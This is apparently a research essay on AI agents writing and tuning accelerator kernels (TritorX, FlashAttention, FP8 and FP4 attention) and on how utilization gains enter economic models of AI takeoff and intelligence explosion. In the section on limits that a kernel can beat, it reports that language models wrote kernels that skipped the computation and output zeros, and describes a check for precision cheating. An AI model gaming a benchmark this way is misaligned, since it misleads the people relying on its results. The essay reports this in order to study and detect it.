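Engineers can shorten the wait by writing software while the chip is still in design. Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs*, tried this at Meta with an agent system called TritorX, using OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B and a simulator of a future MTIA generation. In a single run, TritorX wrote kernels that passed every test for 73.1% of the 568 operations attempted.

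A single run with the same model covered 72.0% of operations on MTIA chips already in service. The lack of a physical chip therefore seems not to have affected coverage, although the new generation belongs to a family that already had a compiler. Many runs on the existing chips, with several models and settings, brought the total to 481 operations, or 84.7%. With 200 chips for testing, a run finished 95% of its work in two hours and the rest in another six to eight.

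Hammond and colleagues did this without giving the model a manual for the chip. They note that documentation for a new accelerator tends to lag behind the rest of its software, and that their early attempts to describe the hardware in a prompt took a lot of manual work. Instead, they gave the model a description of each operation and three examples, and it learned the chip's rules from compiler and debugger messages. That approach depends on a compiler with clear error messages.

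Some kernels that passed the standard tests failed on inputs recorded from four real models. A little over 80% of the kernels passed on these inputs at first, and between 87% and 100% passed after the agent worked on them further.

The simulator run also helped the chip's designers. Hammond and colleagues collected the compiler failures and missing features that the agents ran into and passed them to the compiler and hardware engineers. The engineers can still fix some of these problems in the chip itself before the design goes to the factory.

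TritorX aims only for correct kernels and leaves speed for later. The simulator used, QEMU, imitates what a chip's instructions do but not how long they take, so it offers little guidance for tuning. TritorX's kernels let a chip run most operations on its first day, but perhaps slowly.

### Porting, coverage and the last stretch

Agents clearly shorten the first part of the wait, which is porting kernels to the new chip and covering all the operations that models need. One agent run can do in a day what would take a team of engineers months, and some of this work can happen before the chip ships. This may be the most valuable time saving for a model that cannot run until the last missing kernel is ready.

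The saving from tuning looks smaller. The fleet formula gives a rough estimate, assuming that an agent's share of mature utilization equals its speed relative to hand-tuned code. On familiar instructions, the best agent reached 0.70 of the speed of Arm's hand-tuned kernels. If agents delivered such code on the first day, launch utilization would rise from 0.30 to 0.385 (0.70 × 0.55). With the same one-year lag as before, the fleet's mean utilization would rise from 0.419 to 0.464, a gain of 1.11× and a lead of just over a month.

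On SME2, the best model reached 0.56 of the expert's speed, which corresponds to a launch utilization of 0.31, barely above the 0.30 already assumed for ordinary software. By this measure, agents help least when a new chip needs a new style of programming, which is also when old human-written code is least useful.

In both cases the agents raise the starting point, u₀. It is less clear whether they also shorten τ, the time the rest of the climb takes. Agents climb fast but often level off early. In the Arm tests, most of the improvement came within 40 tool calls, and little came after 60. When the agents' code is still slower than hand-tuned code, people have to finish the job at their own pace, though with more time for the few kernels that matter most. Longer runs by stronger agents can go further, as AVO's did on attention. That agent then needed only about 30 minutes to adapt its kernel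 to a related form of attention. But it had the source code of FlashAttention-4, so human engineers had already done much of the work of learning the chip.

None of these studies followed agents on a major AI chip from its launch. Apple released the M4 in 2024, and none of the studies lists Nvidia's Rubin or Amazon's Trainium among its chips. A direct test would give the same agents a new chip on the day it ships, without any human-written kernels for it, and compare their monthly progress with the vendor's engineers'.

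## A permanently higher ceiling

Tuning brings a kernel closer to its performance ceiling, but some changes move the ceiling itself. The ceiling depends on the chip, the algorithm and the number format. The algorithm determines how many operations and bytes the job takes, and the format determines how large each number is and which of the chip's peak rates applies. For example, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an H100 takes at least 139 microseconds in BF16 and at least 69 in FP8.

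### Limits that a kernel can beat

Hari and colleagues point out that a calculated limit can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. They assume perfect caching, meaning that a kernel reads each input from main memory only once. If the fast on-chip memory is too small for that, the kernel has to fetch some data again, and the calculated limit is out of reach. The limit is too pessimistic if it assumes more work, or higher precision, than the result requires. A kernel can then beat the limit without the chip exceeding its peak.

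Their benchmark problems specify 32-bit numbers, for example, but the AI agents may do the arithmetic in 16 bits. For the 4,096 × 4,096 multiplication, the limit would be 278 microseconds if it were based on TF32, a format that the H100 processes at half the BF16 rate. A 16-bit kernel that took 160 microseconds would beat this limit by 42% but still take 15% longer than the 16-bit limit of 139 microseconds. Hari and colleagues therefore use the 16-bit limit to check for cheating, and they flag any kernel that beats it by more than 10%.

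They also excluded one problem because its output is always zero. The problem is to multiply two matrices, take the largest number in each row, subtract the row's mean and apply GELU. After the second step, each row holds a single number, which equals its own mean, so the subtraction gives zero, and GELU of zero is zero. Language models often wrote kernels that output zeros without multiplying anything. These kernels were correct and took far less time than the matrix multiplication in the stated algorithm would have.

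### Attention without the table of scores

FlashAttention also gets the right answer with less work, but the work it saves is memory traffic. An example is a single attention calculation (one "head" of a model) on an H100 in BF16, for a text of 8,192 tokens. Each token has a query, a key and a value, each a row of 128 numbers. Multiplying one token's query by another's key gives a score. The softmax function turns each token's row of scores into weights that add up to 1, and the token's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

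Dao and colleagues describe the standard algorithm in three steps:

1. Read the queries and keys, and write the table of scores to memory.
2. Read the scores, and write a table of weights.
3. Read the weights and values, and write the output.

Each table has 8,192 × 8,192 entries, or 67 million, and takes up 134 MB. Both tables travel to main memory and back.

FlashAttention does all three steps in one kernel. It holds a tile of perhaps 128 queries on the chip and brings in the keys and values in blocks. For each block, it calculates a small piece of the score table, uses it and discards it. Softmax divides by a sum over the whole row, which the kernel doesn't know until the last block, so it updates a running sum after each block:

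new sum = old sum · e^(old maximum − new maximum) + Σ e^(score − new maximum)

Suppose the first block has scores of 2 and 1, and the second has 4 and 3. After the first block, the maximum is 2 and the sum is 1 + e^(−1) = 1.368. The second block raises the maximum to 4, so the kernel multiplies the old sum by e^(−2), which gives 0.185, and adds 1.368 for the new scores. The total is 1.553, the same as if the kernel had processed all four scores at once. The kernel also multiplies its unfinished output by the same factor and divides by the sum at the end, so the result is exact apart from rounding.

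The memory traffic for the 8,192 tokens is then:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention with perfect caching |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys, values and output | 8 MB | 8 MB |
| Scores, written and read | 268 MB | 0 |
| Weights, written and read | 268 MB | 0 |
| Time to move the data | 163 µs | 2.5 µs |
| Time for the matrix arithmetic | 35 µs | 35 µs |
| Lower bound on runtime | 163 µs | 35 µs |

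A standard attention kernel could use at most 21% of the chip's peak performance, however well someone wrote it. Software optimization raises that ceiling by a factor of 4.7.

Perfect caching is a fair assumption here. Each of the 64 query tiles requires all the keys and values, but together these take up only 4 MB and the H100 has a 50 MB cache, so most of the repeated reads never reach main memory. Even with no caching, the kernel would move 273 MB, which takes 81 microseconds, half the time of the standard algorithm.

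Dao and colleagues measured the effect on an A100, with the language model GPT-2 and texts of 1,024 tokens. Memory traffic for the forward and backward passes fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes, and the time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic because it recalculates the scores in the backward pass instead of storing them, but it was still 5.7 times as fast.

Better register allocation can bring a kernel closer to the ceiling but cannot raise it. Registers are the small, fast storage next to a chip's arithmetic units, and a kernel that uses them badly spends time waiting. If a standard attention kernel takes 200 microseconds, a programmer who reorganizes its registers might bring it down toward 163. It can't go lower because the kernel still has to move 545 MB of data, which takes that long.

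### How faster matrix units moved the limit

With the tables gone, matrix arithmetic limited speed on the H100. On the B200, which has faster matrix units, the exponentials take as long as the matrix arithmetic. For a tile of M queries and N keys, Zadouri and colleagues count 4 · M · N · 128 ÷ 8,192 cycles of matrix arithmetic, which equals the M · N ÷ 16 cycles they count for the exponentials.

Any further gain in matrix speed then leaves the exponentials as the limit. The table applies the same count to other chips and formats, for 256 queries and 128 keys, and leaves out all other limits:

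| Chip and format | Matrix cycles | Exponential cycles | Lower bound | Lower bound with a quarter of the exponentials in software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, BF16 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| B200, BF16 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| B200, FP8 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 1,536 |
| B200, FP4 | 512 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 1,536 |
| B300, FP8 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The last column refers to FlashAttention-4's software exponential, which calculates some exponentials on the chip's ordinary multiply-and-add units. The kernel first converts each exponential to a power of two and splits the exponent into a whole number and a fraction. To get 2^(−3.4), for example, it uses 2^(−4) · 2^(0.6). The whole-number part requires only a change to the bits that store a number's exponent. For the fraction f, the kernel uses a polynomial, whose coefficients Zadouri and colleagues give as:

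2^f ≈ 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f² + 0.0771f³

At f = 0.6 the polynomial gives 1.5156, while the true value is 1.5157. Its largest relative error is about 0.009%, while rounding to BF16 can introduce an error of 0.39%, so the approximation barely changes the rounded result. FlashAttention-4 handles only 10% to 25% of the exponentials this way, because the method needs extra registers and takes longer than the hardware instruction.

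In BF16 on the B200, computing exponentials in software does not change the simple bound of 2,048 cycles. It still helps, because when both kinds of unit are fully loaded, a delay in one holds up the other. By this count, it raises utilization. In FP8, the exponentials are the limit, so computing a quarter of them in software raises the ceiling by a third.

The gain depends on the ratio between the speeds of the two kinds of unit, and Nvidia changed that ratio with the B300, which computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200. Velikonivtsev, Koltakov and Kuznedelev (2026), in *FLAMIA*, built 8-bit attention kernels for both chips. On the B300, switching off the software exponential made the kernel 17% to 33% faster in their pure 8-bit configuration, so the gain from the B200 didn't carry over there. It could return if a later chip again speeds up matrix arithmetic alone.

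The backward pass is limited instead by how fast each processor reads its own on-chip memory. Zadouri and colleagues count 3,328 cycles for this memory traffic and 2,560 for the matrix work. They cut the traffic to 2,688 cycles by having two neighbouring processors share the loading of a matrix, which applies the idea behind tiling one level closer to the arithmetic units. This raises the ceiling by 24%, but it relies on a mode that Blackwell introduced.

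### A test of permanence

These cases suggest testing whether a technique's gain survives a change of chip. Engineers would write the best kernel they can for the new chip with the technique and the best they can without it, then compare the two. Both kernels need fresh tuning, because a sound technique could fail the test in code written for the old chip.

Register tuning doesn't raise the ceiling permanently. On Hopper, FlashAttention-3 uses extra registers to hide the time softmax takes, which leaves fewer for large blocks. According to *Sim-FA* (2026), FlashAttention-3's programmers settled this trade-off by profiling. Blackwell's matrix units write their results to a separate 256 KB memory in each processor, so the trade-off is different and the old settings offer no advantage. *MpFA* (2026) finds that even within the Blackwell generation, attention kernels for consumer chips can't fully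 exploit the data-center chips, which have this separate memory.

Tiling passes this test. For long texts, standard attention does about 64 operations for each byte it moves. To run at its BF16 peak, an A100 needs about 156 operations per byte, an H100 295 and a B200 281. By avoiding the tables, tiling therefore raises the ceiling by about 2.4 times on the A100, 4.6 on the H100 and 4.4 on the B200. Tiling would stop mattering only on a chip whose memory was several times faster relative to its arithmetic. The tile size does need retuning, since it depends on how much on-chip memory a processor has.

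A lower-precision format can be used only where both the hardware and the required accuracy allow it. The A100 has no FP8 matrix units, and Hopper has none for FP4. Even with hardware support, the gain can be well below the rise in peak speed. FP8 has twice the peak speed of BF16, but the 8-bit kernels of Velikonivtsev and colleagues were only about 1.2 times as fast as FlashAttention-4 in BF16 on most of their B200 training workloads. FP4 has four times the peak speed of BF16, and the kernel in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (Hu, 2026) reached up to 2.13 times the BF16 speed for inference. Reaching that speed required replacing many of the exponentials. An FP4 number can have only eight magnitudes before scaling, so the kernel picks one of them directly from the score.

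For training, 4 bits currently seem too few for some parts of attention. When Hu stored both the weights and the values in the 4-bit format MXFP4, every training run diverged, meaning that the model stopped learning properly. Velikonivtsev and colleagues found that their all-4-bit version was slower than their 8-bit one, partly because it needs separate copies of each matrix for different multiplications. It also ended with a slightly higher training error than training in BF16. With 8 bits, a one-billion-parameter model trained almost as well as in BF16.

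Accuracy can be hard to check. Low-precision formats often store a block of numbers with one shared scale. If the block includes a later token, that token can change how the kernel rounds earlier ones, which leaks information about the text the model is supposed to predict. Velikonivtsev and colleagues found that a model trained with a leaking kernel looked better when they evaluated it with the same kernel and worse with exact attention.

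### Counting each gain once

A higher ceiling can raise effective compute (H · u · S) through any of its three factors, so it is easy to count twice. Tiling belongs under utilization, u, because the useful operations and the chip's peak stay the same while the time falls. Suppose one analyst finds that tiling has tripled a training run's utilization, and another finds that the model now needs a third of the GPU-hours and attributes the saving to algorithmic efficiency, S. Multiplying their results gives a ninefold gain, but the company gets only three times as much from its chips.

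Dao and colleagues' GPT-2 measurement could lead to a smaller error of this kind. Attention became 5.7 times as fast, but the chip's rate of arithmetic rose by a factor of 6.4 because the kernel also repeated some calculations. The repeated calculations aren't useful operations, so utilization rose by a factor of 5.7.

A new number format changes the peak, so the analyst has to choose one definition of peak and use it throughout. In the GPT-3 benchmark, an H100 did 534 trillion useful operations per second in BF16 and 782 trillion in FP8, a gain of 1.46×. If the BF16 peak is used for both formats, utilization rises from 0.54 to 0.79. If each format's own peak is used, the peak H doubles and utilization falls to 0.395. Both methods give 1.46×, but combining the doubled peak with the utilization of 0.79 wrongly gives 2.9×.

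An approximate form of attention that ignores most pairs of tokens would count under algorithmic efficiency instead, if the model remains as good.

### One raise and a series of raises

A gain that survives every change of chip is permanent, but it raises effective compute once and doesn't change its growth rate. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 three times as fast as two widely used implementations. If that gain applied to all AI training and installed compute tripled yearly, each later level of effective compute would arrive one year earlier. Their gain over a faster baseline, the speed record for training the language model BERT, was 15%, which is worth about a month and a half under the same assumptions.

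A lasting increase in the growth rate requires the ceiling to keep rising. If new ideas raised it by 25% every year, and kernels kept pace, useful compute would grow 3.75× a year instead of 3× for as long as the ideas kept coming. The increases also have to remain large enough. If the first idea doubled the ceiling, the next raised it by 1.41× and the one after by 1.19×, with each factor the square root of the one before, the total gain would approach but never exceed 4×, even if the series never ended.

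Such series will probably run out. Savings in memory traffic count as gains in utilization, which cannot exceed 100%, and FlashAttention-4 already reaches 71% of the B200's peak in BF16. Dao and colleagues also prove that no exact attention algorithm can improve on how FlashAttention's memory traffic grows with text length across all sizes of on-chip memory. Constant-factor savings are still possible, but little is left to save once a kernel reads its inputs only once and writes only its output. Number formats can also shrink only so far. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and two more would leave a single bit.

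However, these limits apply to a fixed calculation, and companies that want a capable model can change the calculation. Dao and colleagues' block-sparse version of FlashAttention skips whole blocks of the score table and runs two to four times as fast as the exact version. Other designs let several heads share the same keys and values, which leaves less data to move. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that this adds to the savings from tiling. ICLR Blogposts' *The Evolution of FlashAttention* objects that approximate methods reduce accuracy and often suit the hardware poorly, so large models still rely on exact attention. That is less true now that engineers tune kernels for sparse attention and for less compute-intensive alternatives such as GatedDeltaNet.

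The reply seems right but incomplete, because the series then continues through algorithmic efficiency, which has no obvious upper limit, whereas utilization cannot exceed 1. But new ideas for improving algorithmic efficiency aren't guaranteed. Skipping three quarters of the score table makes attention at most four times as fast, and speeding up a model that already does this requires a different idea.

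## What each kind of gain does in growth and takeoff models

Faster kernels give a company more useful compute. If AI systems do its research, some of that compute goes into finding better algorithms, which let the same chips do more research. This feedback could turn a one-time gain into a lasting increase in the growth rate, as extra study time does in Lucas's model, or it could only make the one-time gain bigger. The outcome depends mainly on r, the returns to software research, and estimates of r vary widely.

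### The research equation

Most models of AI takeoff build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. For algorithmic efficiency, S, it reads

growth of S = θ · E^λ · S^(−β)

E is research effort, and the constant θ sets the overall speed. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.41× as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as S rises. According to Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), these two effects are usually called "stepping on toes" and "fishing out".

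The ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, is the number of times S doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. With r at 0.7 and effort doubling every year, S grows by a factor of 2^0.7, or 1.62, a year. If effort stops growing, the growth rate of S falls toward zero. Economists call this kind of model semi-endogenous because research drives growth, but growth lasts only if something outside the model, such as a rising population, keeps adding researchers.

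When AI does all the research, the supply of researchers depends on S itself. Effort is then proportional to effective compute, H · u · S, and the equation becomes

growth of S = θ · (H · u)^λ · S^(λ − β)

If r is below 1, λ − β is negative, and every rise in S slows further growth. If r is exactly 1, S drops out of the right-hand side. If r is above 1, every rise in S speeds up further growth.

### A single gain of 25%

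Suppose better kernels raise utilization by a factor m of 1.25, once and for good, and let λ be 0.5.

With r below 1 and installed compute growing at a steady rate g, the growth of S settles where the push from new chips just offsets the increasing difficulty of research. S then grows at g · r/(1 − r), and effective compute grows at g/(1 − r). Utilization doesn't appear in either formula, so the gain leaves long-run growth unchanged. It does raise the level. On the long-run path, S is proportional to (H · u)^(r/(1−r)), so effective compute ends up higher by a factor of

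m^(1/(1−r))

With r at 0.7, this is 1.25^3.33, or 2.10×. The feedback takes years to raise the gain from 1.25× to that level. If installed compute triples yearly, effective compute after one year is 1.57 times what it would have been without the gain. The ratio is 1.78 after two years and 2.04 after five.

In the long run, the feedback doesn't change how many months of lead a gain provides, because it multiplies the logarithms of both the gain and the yearly growth factor by 1/(1 − r). With r at 0.7 and yearly tripling, the feedback turns a 1.25× gain into 2.10×, but effective compute then grows 39× a year. At that rate, 2.10× equals 2.4 months of growth, the same as 1.25× without feedback. The 39× rate is far above the roughly tenfold yearly growth of recent years because the equation assumes that AI does all the research.

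With r exactly 1 and a fixed stock of chips, the growth rate of S is constant at θ · (H · u)^λ. The gain permanently multiplies this rate by m^λ, a 12% increase. If S had been tripling every year, it would now grow 3.4× a year. A single improvement therefore has a true growth effect, but only if r is exactly 1 and the number of chips stays fixed. At r = 0.95, growth would also jump by 12%, but the advantage would slowly fade. If r is 1 and installed compute keeps tripling every year, the growth rate of S is multiplied by 1.73 each year even without kernel improvements, and the gain again only brings the curve forward by 2.4 months.

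When r is above 1 and the chips are fixed, S in the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Starting from a growth rate g₀, the wait is

1 ÷ ((λ − β) · g₀)

A gain in utilization multiplies g₀ by m^λ, so it multiplies the wait by m^(−λ), or 0.89. For r = 1.25 (β = 0.4) and an initial growth rate that would triple S in a year, the wait falls from 9.1 years to 8.1. The gain always saves 11% of the time remaining, which is about two and a half months when two years are left and less than a week when two months are left.

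Nobody should read the runaway date as a forecast. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite capability, and notes that an upper limit would bend the curve into an S shape before then. The date is still useful for comparing how quickly two histories speed up. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is 1.1 in this example. The threshold is 1 in both notations.)

In all three cases, a one-time gain has the same effect as a larger θ. It makes research faster without changing how the speed responds to S. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) has a similar result in a model of successive development cycles. Improvements compound from cycle to cycle when the feedback is stronger than the rate at which research gets harder. Higher baseline productivity speeds up progress without changing whether improvements compound.

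### While utilization is still climbing

A one-time gain need not arrive all at once. AI systems might keep writing better kernels as they improve, so that u rises along with S. With a fixed stock of chips, the growth of S compared with its starting value is then

(u ÷ starting u)^λ · (S ÷ starting S)^(λ − β)

If r is below 1, the first factor speeds up growth and the second slows it. Suppose r is 0.7 and utilization starts at 0.40 and rises in proportion to S. Growth of S accelerates until utilization reaches 1. By then, S is 2.5 times its starting value and is growing 30% faster than at the start. After that, utilization can't rise any further, and growth slows as research gets harder.

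The formula also limits how long any such spurt can last. Growth of S stays above its starting rate only while S has risen by less than

(highest u ÷ starting u)^(r/(1−r))

This holds however quickly or slowly utilization climbs:

| Returns to research (r) | Rise in S before growth is back at its starting rate, if u goes from 0.40 to 0.55 | The same, if u goes from 0.40 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 2.5× |
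| 0.7 | 2.1× | 8.5× |
| 0.9 | 18× | 3,800× |

If S starts out tripling yearly and r is 0.7, growth falls back to its starting rate within about eight months when utilization stops at 0.55, and within two years even if utilization reaches 1. With r close to 1, the faster growth can last much longer, but the increase remains mild. At λ = 0.5, growth never exceeds 1.58 times its starting rate in the last column, or 1.17 times in the middle one.

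In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use kernels as an example of a "growth spurt", because if kernel efficiency is at 50%, it can only double. They also expect a spurt to end if AI can reduce only one part of the total compute a model requires, much as in Amdahl's law.

The spurt could matter if it carried AI past some threshold, for instance if the extra research it made possible let AI take over tasks that people had been doing. The lasting change would then come from the automation, and the kernels would have made it happen sooner. The equation leaves out this possibility because it assumes full automation from the start.

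### Shorter lags and rising ceilings

In a growing fleet, a shorter maturation lag has the same effect as a one-time rise in utilization. When installed compute triples yearly, cutting the lag from a year to three months multiplies average utilization by 1.18. With r at 0.7, the feedback increases this factor to 1.75, and the lead stays at 1.8 months.

Many takeoff models, however, hold the stock of chips fixed. A fixed fleet eventually reaches ū whatever its lag, so at r = 1 a shorter lag doesn't raise growth permanently, whereas a higher ū would. For r above 1, if the fleet stops growing on the same day that its lag drops from a year to three months, the runaway date comes about a month sooner, whether it was three years away or thirty.

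A ceiling that keeps rising acts like faster growth in the number of chips. Suppose new ideas raise the ceiling by 25% every year and kernels keep pace. At r = 0.7, the one-time gain multiplied effective compute by 2.10 in total. The continuing rise eventually contributes an extra factor of 2.10 every year, which takes growth from 39× a year to 82×. A continuing rise therefore increases the growth rate even with r below 1. With r equal to 1 and a fixed number of chips, the growth rate of S would itself rise by 12% a year.

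These figures treat the 25% as a gift from outside the model. In reality someone has to find the ideas, and they may get harder to find. If AI does that research too, the ceiling needs an equation of its own, with its own returns, r_c. Both kinds of research then draw on the same effective compute, and its long-run growth rate is

g ÷ (1 − r − r_c)

Growth becomes explosive when r + r_c exceeds 1, even if each is below 1 alone. Kernel research could also add to this sum while large gains remain. But its returns must fall to zero as utilization approaches its upper bound, so it cannot keep the sum above 1 for long.

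### Estimates of r

The conventional way to estimate r is to compare growth rates. In the conventional model, as Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes it, if algorithms have improved faster than the research inputs behind them have grown, r is above 1 and full automation would lead to an explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues take algorithmic efficiency to be tripling each year. They also have research effort tripling, based on staff growth of two to three times a year and growth in chips of 3.3 times. This gives r = ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1, right on the threshold. But the studies they review put algorithmic progress anywhere from 1.5× to 10× a year. If research effort triples in every case, r comes out as follows:

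| What the estimate covers | Algorithmic progress per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5× | 0.37 |
| Pretraining at the largest scale | 2.5× | 0.83 |
| Pretraining, the estimate behind r = 1 | 3× | 1.0 |
| All training methods, 2025 estimate | 3.5× | 1.14 |
| All training methods, 2026 estimate | 10× | 2.1 |

The growth of effort is also uncertain. If effort only doubles each year, 3× progress implies an r of 1.58. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out because they don't know how much of total spending it represents. Including it would raise measured effort and lower r, unless algorithmic progress also sped up.

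Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates a median r of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It starts with Epoch AI's finding that the efficiency of training image-recognition models doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. Forethought doubles this figure to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable AI researchers, then raises it to about 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. Without growth in compute for experiments, the figure falls to 3, and without the larger scale of hardware that made some new algorithms possible, it falls to 1.7. Forethought then subtracts 0.5 because good ideas may have become scarcer by the time AI takes over the research.

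Several of those steps are educated guesses, and each is large enough to move the result across the threshold. Forethought says the same of its inputs in general. Data from other software are also inconclusive. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) lists an r of 0.825 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.3 for other software.

Utilization can distort these estimates. Suppose effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple in a year, so that r is 1, and utilization also rises by 25%. An analyst who measures progress by GPU-hours saved would see a gain of 3.75× and calculate an r of ln 3.75 ÷ ln 3, or 1.20. Because of a one-time kernel gain, the analyst would predict an explosion in a case that is actually borderline. Over five years of data, the same 25% would add only 0.04 to r, so the error is largest in short series.

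Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, review measures of both kinds. By one estimate, the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halves about every eight months. Utilization does not affect this measure if compute is counted in operations. The other measure, tokens per dollar at equal quality, doubled about every 3.6 months. It includes gains from better kernels, as well as from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. They settle on a doubling time of about six months, between the two.

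### Utilization inside Forethought's model

Forethought defines software as every source of AI progress other than additional compute. Eth and Davidson also count nearly everything except raw hardware as software, including "efficiency tweaks". A faster kernel therefore counts as software in both analyses, and its gain is part of S, not a separate u.

The result changes considerably if a 25% kernel gain is put into S, with r at 0.7 and installed compute tripling yearly. The research equation then counts the gain as progress already made, which makes further progress harder. After two years, effective compute is only 1.08 times what it would have been without the gain, and the advantage eventually disappears. With utilization as a separate factor, the same gain grew to 1.78× and then 2.10×. Keeping utilization separate seems better for a one-time gain, because a programmer who removes idle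 cycles from attention hasn't used up any ideas for training methods.

The choice hardly affects the overall size of a takeoff. Forethought assumes that once AI can fully automate AI research, software can still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before reaching its effective limits. Raising utilization from 0.40 to 1 would provide 0.4 of an order of magnitude, which is between 2% and 7% of the orders of magnitude remaining.

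Forethought assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches those limits. At its central values, r starts at 1.2 and reaches zero after software improves by 11 orders of magnitude, so it passes 1 after about 1.8 orders of magnitude, or a roughly 70-fold improvement. Progress accelerates until that point and then slows down. In the simulations, the chance that at least three years of AI progress at the recent pace happen within one year is about 60%, and the chance for ten years is about 20%.

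A separate utilization gain could still make this happen sooner. In Forethought's model, research effort combines AI labor and compute for experiments, and more useful compute increases both. With the model's central value of 0.6 for λ, a 25% gain multiplies the speed of software progress by 1.25^0.6, a 14% increase. Each stage of the takeoff then takes 12.5% less time, but software runs into the same limits.

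### The software-hardware model

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects AI research to the rest of the economy. Better software can help design better chips, and higher output can pay for more of them. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity (growth to infinity in finite time) within six years.

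Their 2025 slides show why so little automation elsewhere can matter. AI labor in the model is software quality times the number of chips times the calculations each chip performs. If f is the share of tasks that AI has automated in each sector, growth is explosive when

0.5 · f(general research) + f(production) + r · f(software research) + 5 · f(chip research) > 1

The 5 is the return to chip research, estimated from the history of Moore's law. If r is 0.825, the Stockfish value, fully automating software research isn't enough. Adding 5% automation in the other three sectors brings the sum to 1.15, of which 0.25 comes from chip research.

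The formula has no term for the level of utilization, so a one-time gain cannot move an economy across the threshold. But an analyst who uses the model still has to decide how to classify kernel improvements. If "calculations per chip" means calculations actually performed, kernel research would count as chip research and get a return of 5, as if each doubling of effort doubled utilization five times. A chip at 0.40 utilization cannot double it even twice. The Moore's law estimate comes from decades of new hardware and does not measure gains from software on an existing chip.

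In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, Forethought gives rough odds that each feedback loop would sustain accelerating progress. It puts software alone at about 50%, better chip technology at about 65% and higher chip production at about 80%. Kernel optimization contributes to the software loop, which has the lowest odds of the three.

### How strong the feedback is now

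Full automation is an assumption about the future. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether today's partly automated research already feeds back strongly enough. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. The feedback is self-sustaining if this product exceeds 1:

r × (rise in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of growth in algorithmic efficiency)

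Growth here is measured in natural logarithms. With r at 1 and the last factor at about 6.5, each additional index point has to raise research effort by about 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points the index had risen since early 2025, that gain is about 9% per point. The product is then about 0.56, a little over half the required value.

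Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they see signs that the feedback is getting stronger. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, called the calibration very loose and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

If utilization feeds back into research as strongly as algorithmic efficiency does, with a feedback parameter of 0.56, a 25% gain in utilization would grow to 1.25^(1/0.44), or about 1.66×, in the long run.

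In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give inference efficiency its own research equation, where kernel improvements naturally fit. Better inference code lets a company run more AI researchers, which can improve both inference and training. This second loop adds to the main one, so it could push the total past the threshold when the main loop alone falls short.

Their best evidence suggests that this loop is currently weak. METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared the cost of their gains with the cost of human gains. Each 1% speed-up had cost roughly $2,500 in human labor. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress mostly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. If spending more on inference soon stops producing discoveries, making inference cheaper won't produce many either.

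### When experiments need chips

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) treats an explosion as possible but lists compute for experiments among the things that could slow it down. A company with ten times as many AI researchers and the same chips might just have a longer queue of experiments.

How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace testing. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportion. Forethought uses a value of 1. The table shows total research effort, relative to a starting value of 1, when labor and experiments initially matter equally:

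| Change | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.5 | Fixed proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms give 10× the AI labor | 3.16 | 1.82 | 1 |
| Utilization rises 1.25× | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Both | 3.95 | 2.27 | 1.25 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited AI labor could only double research effort. We would therefore learn a lot about takeoff from better evidence on the true value, but little evidence exists. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from changes in the relative cost of staff and compute at AI companies. In a paper with Cunningham and other colleagues, they call the findings inconclusive.

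One reply is that higher utilization acts like more chips and so gets around the bottleneck. The table supports this for a single gain. Higher utilization lets the same hardware run more AI researchers and more experiments, so its benefit doesn't depend on how well one replaces the other. The reply also works against a related objection, that some algorithms pay off only in larger training runs. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability is proportional to

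min(A, T) · T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the compute used for training. When T is the smaller of the two, better algorithms achieve nothing. But 25% higher utilization raises T by 25% on the same chips, and capability by 56% if the algorithms are already good enough.

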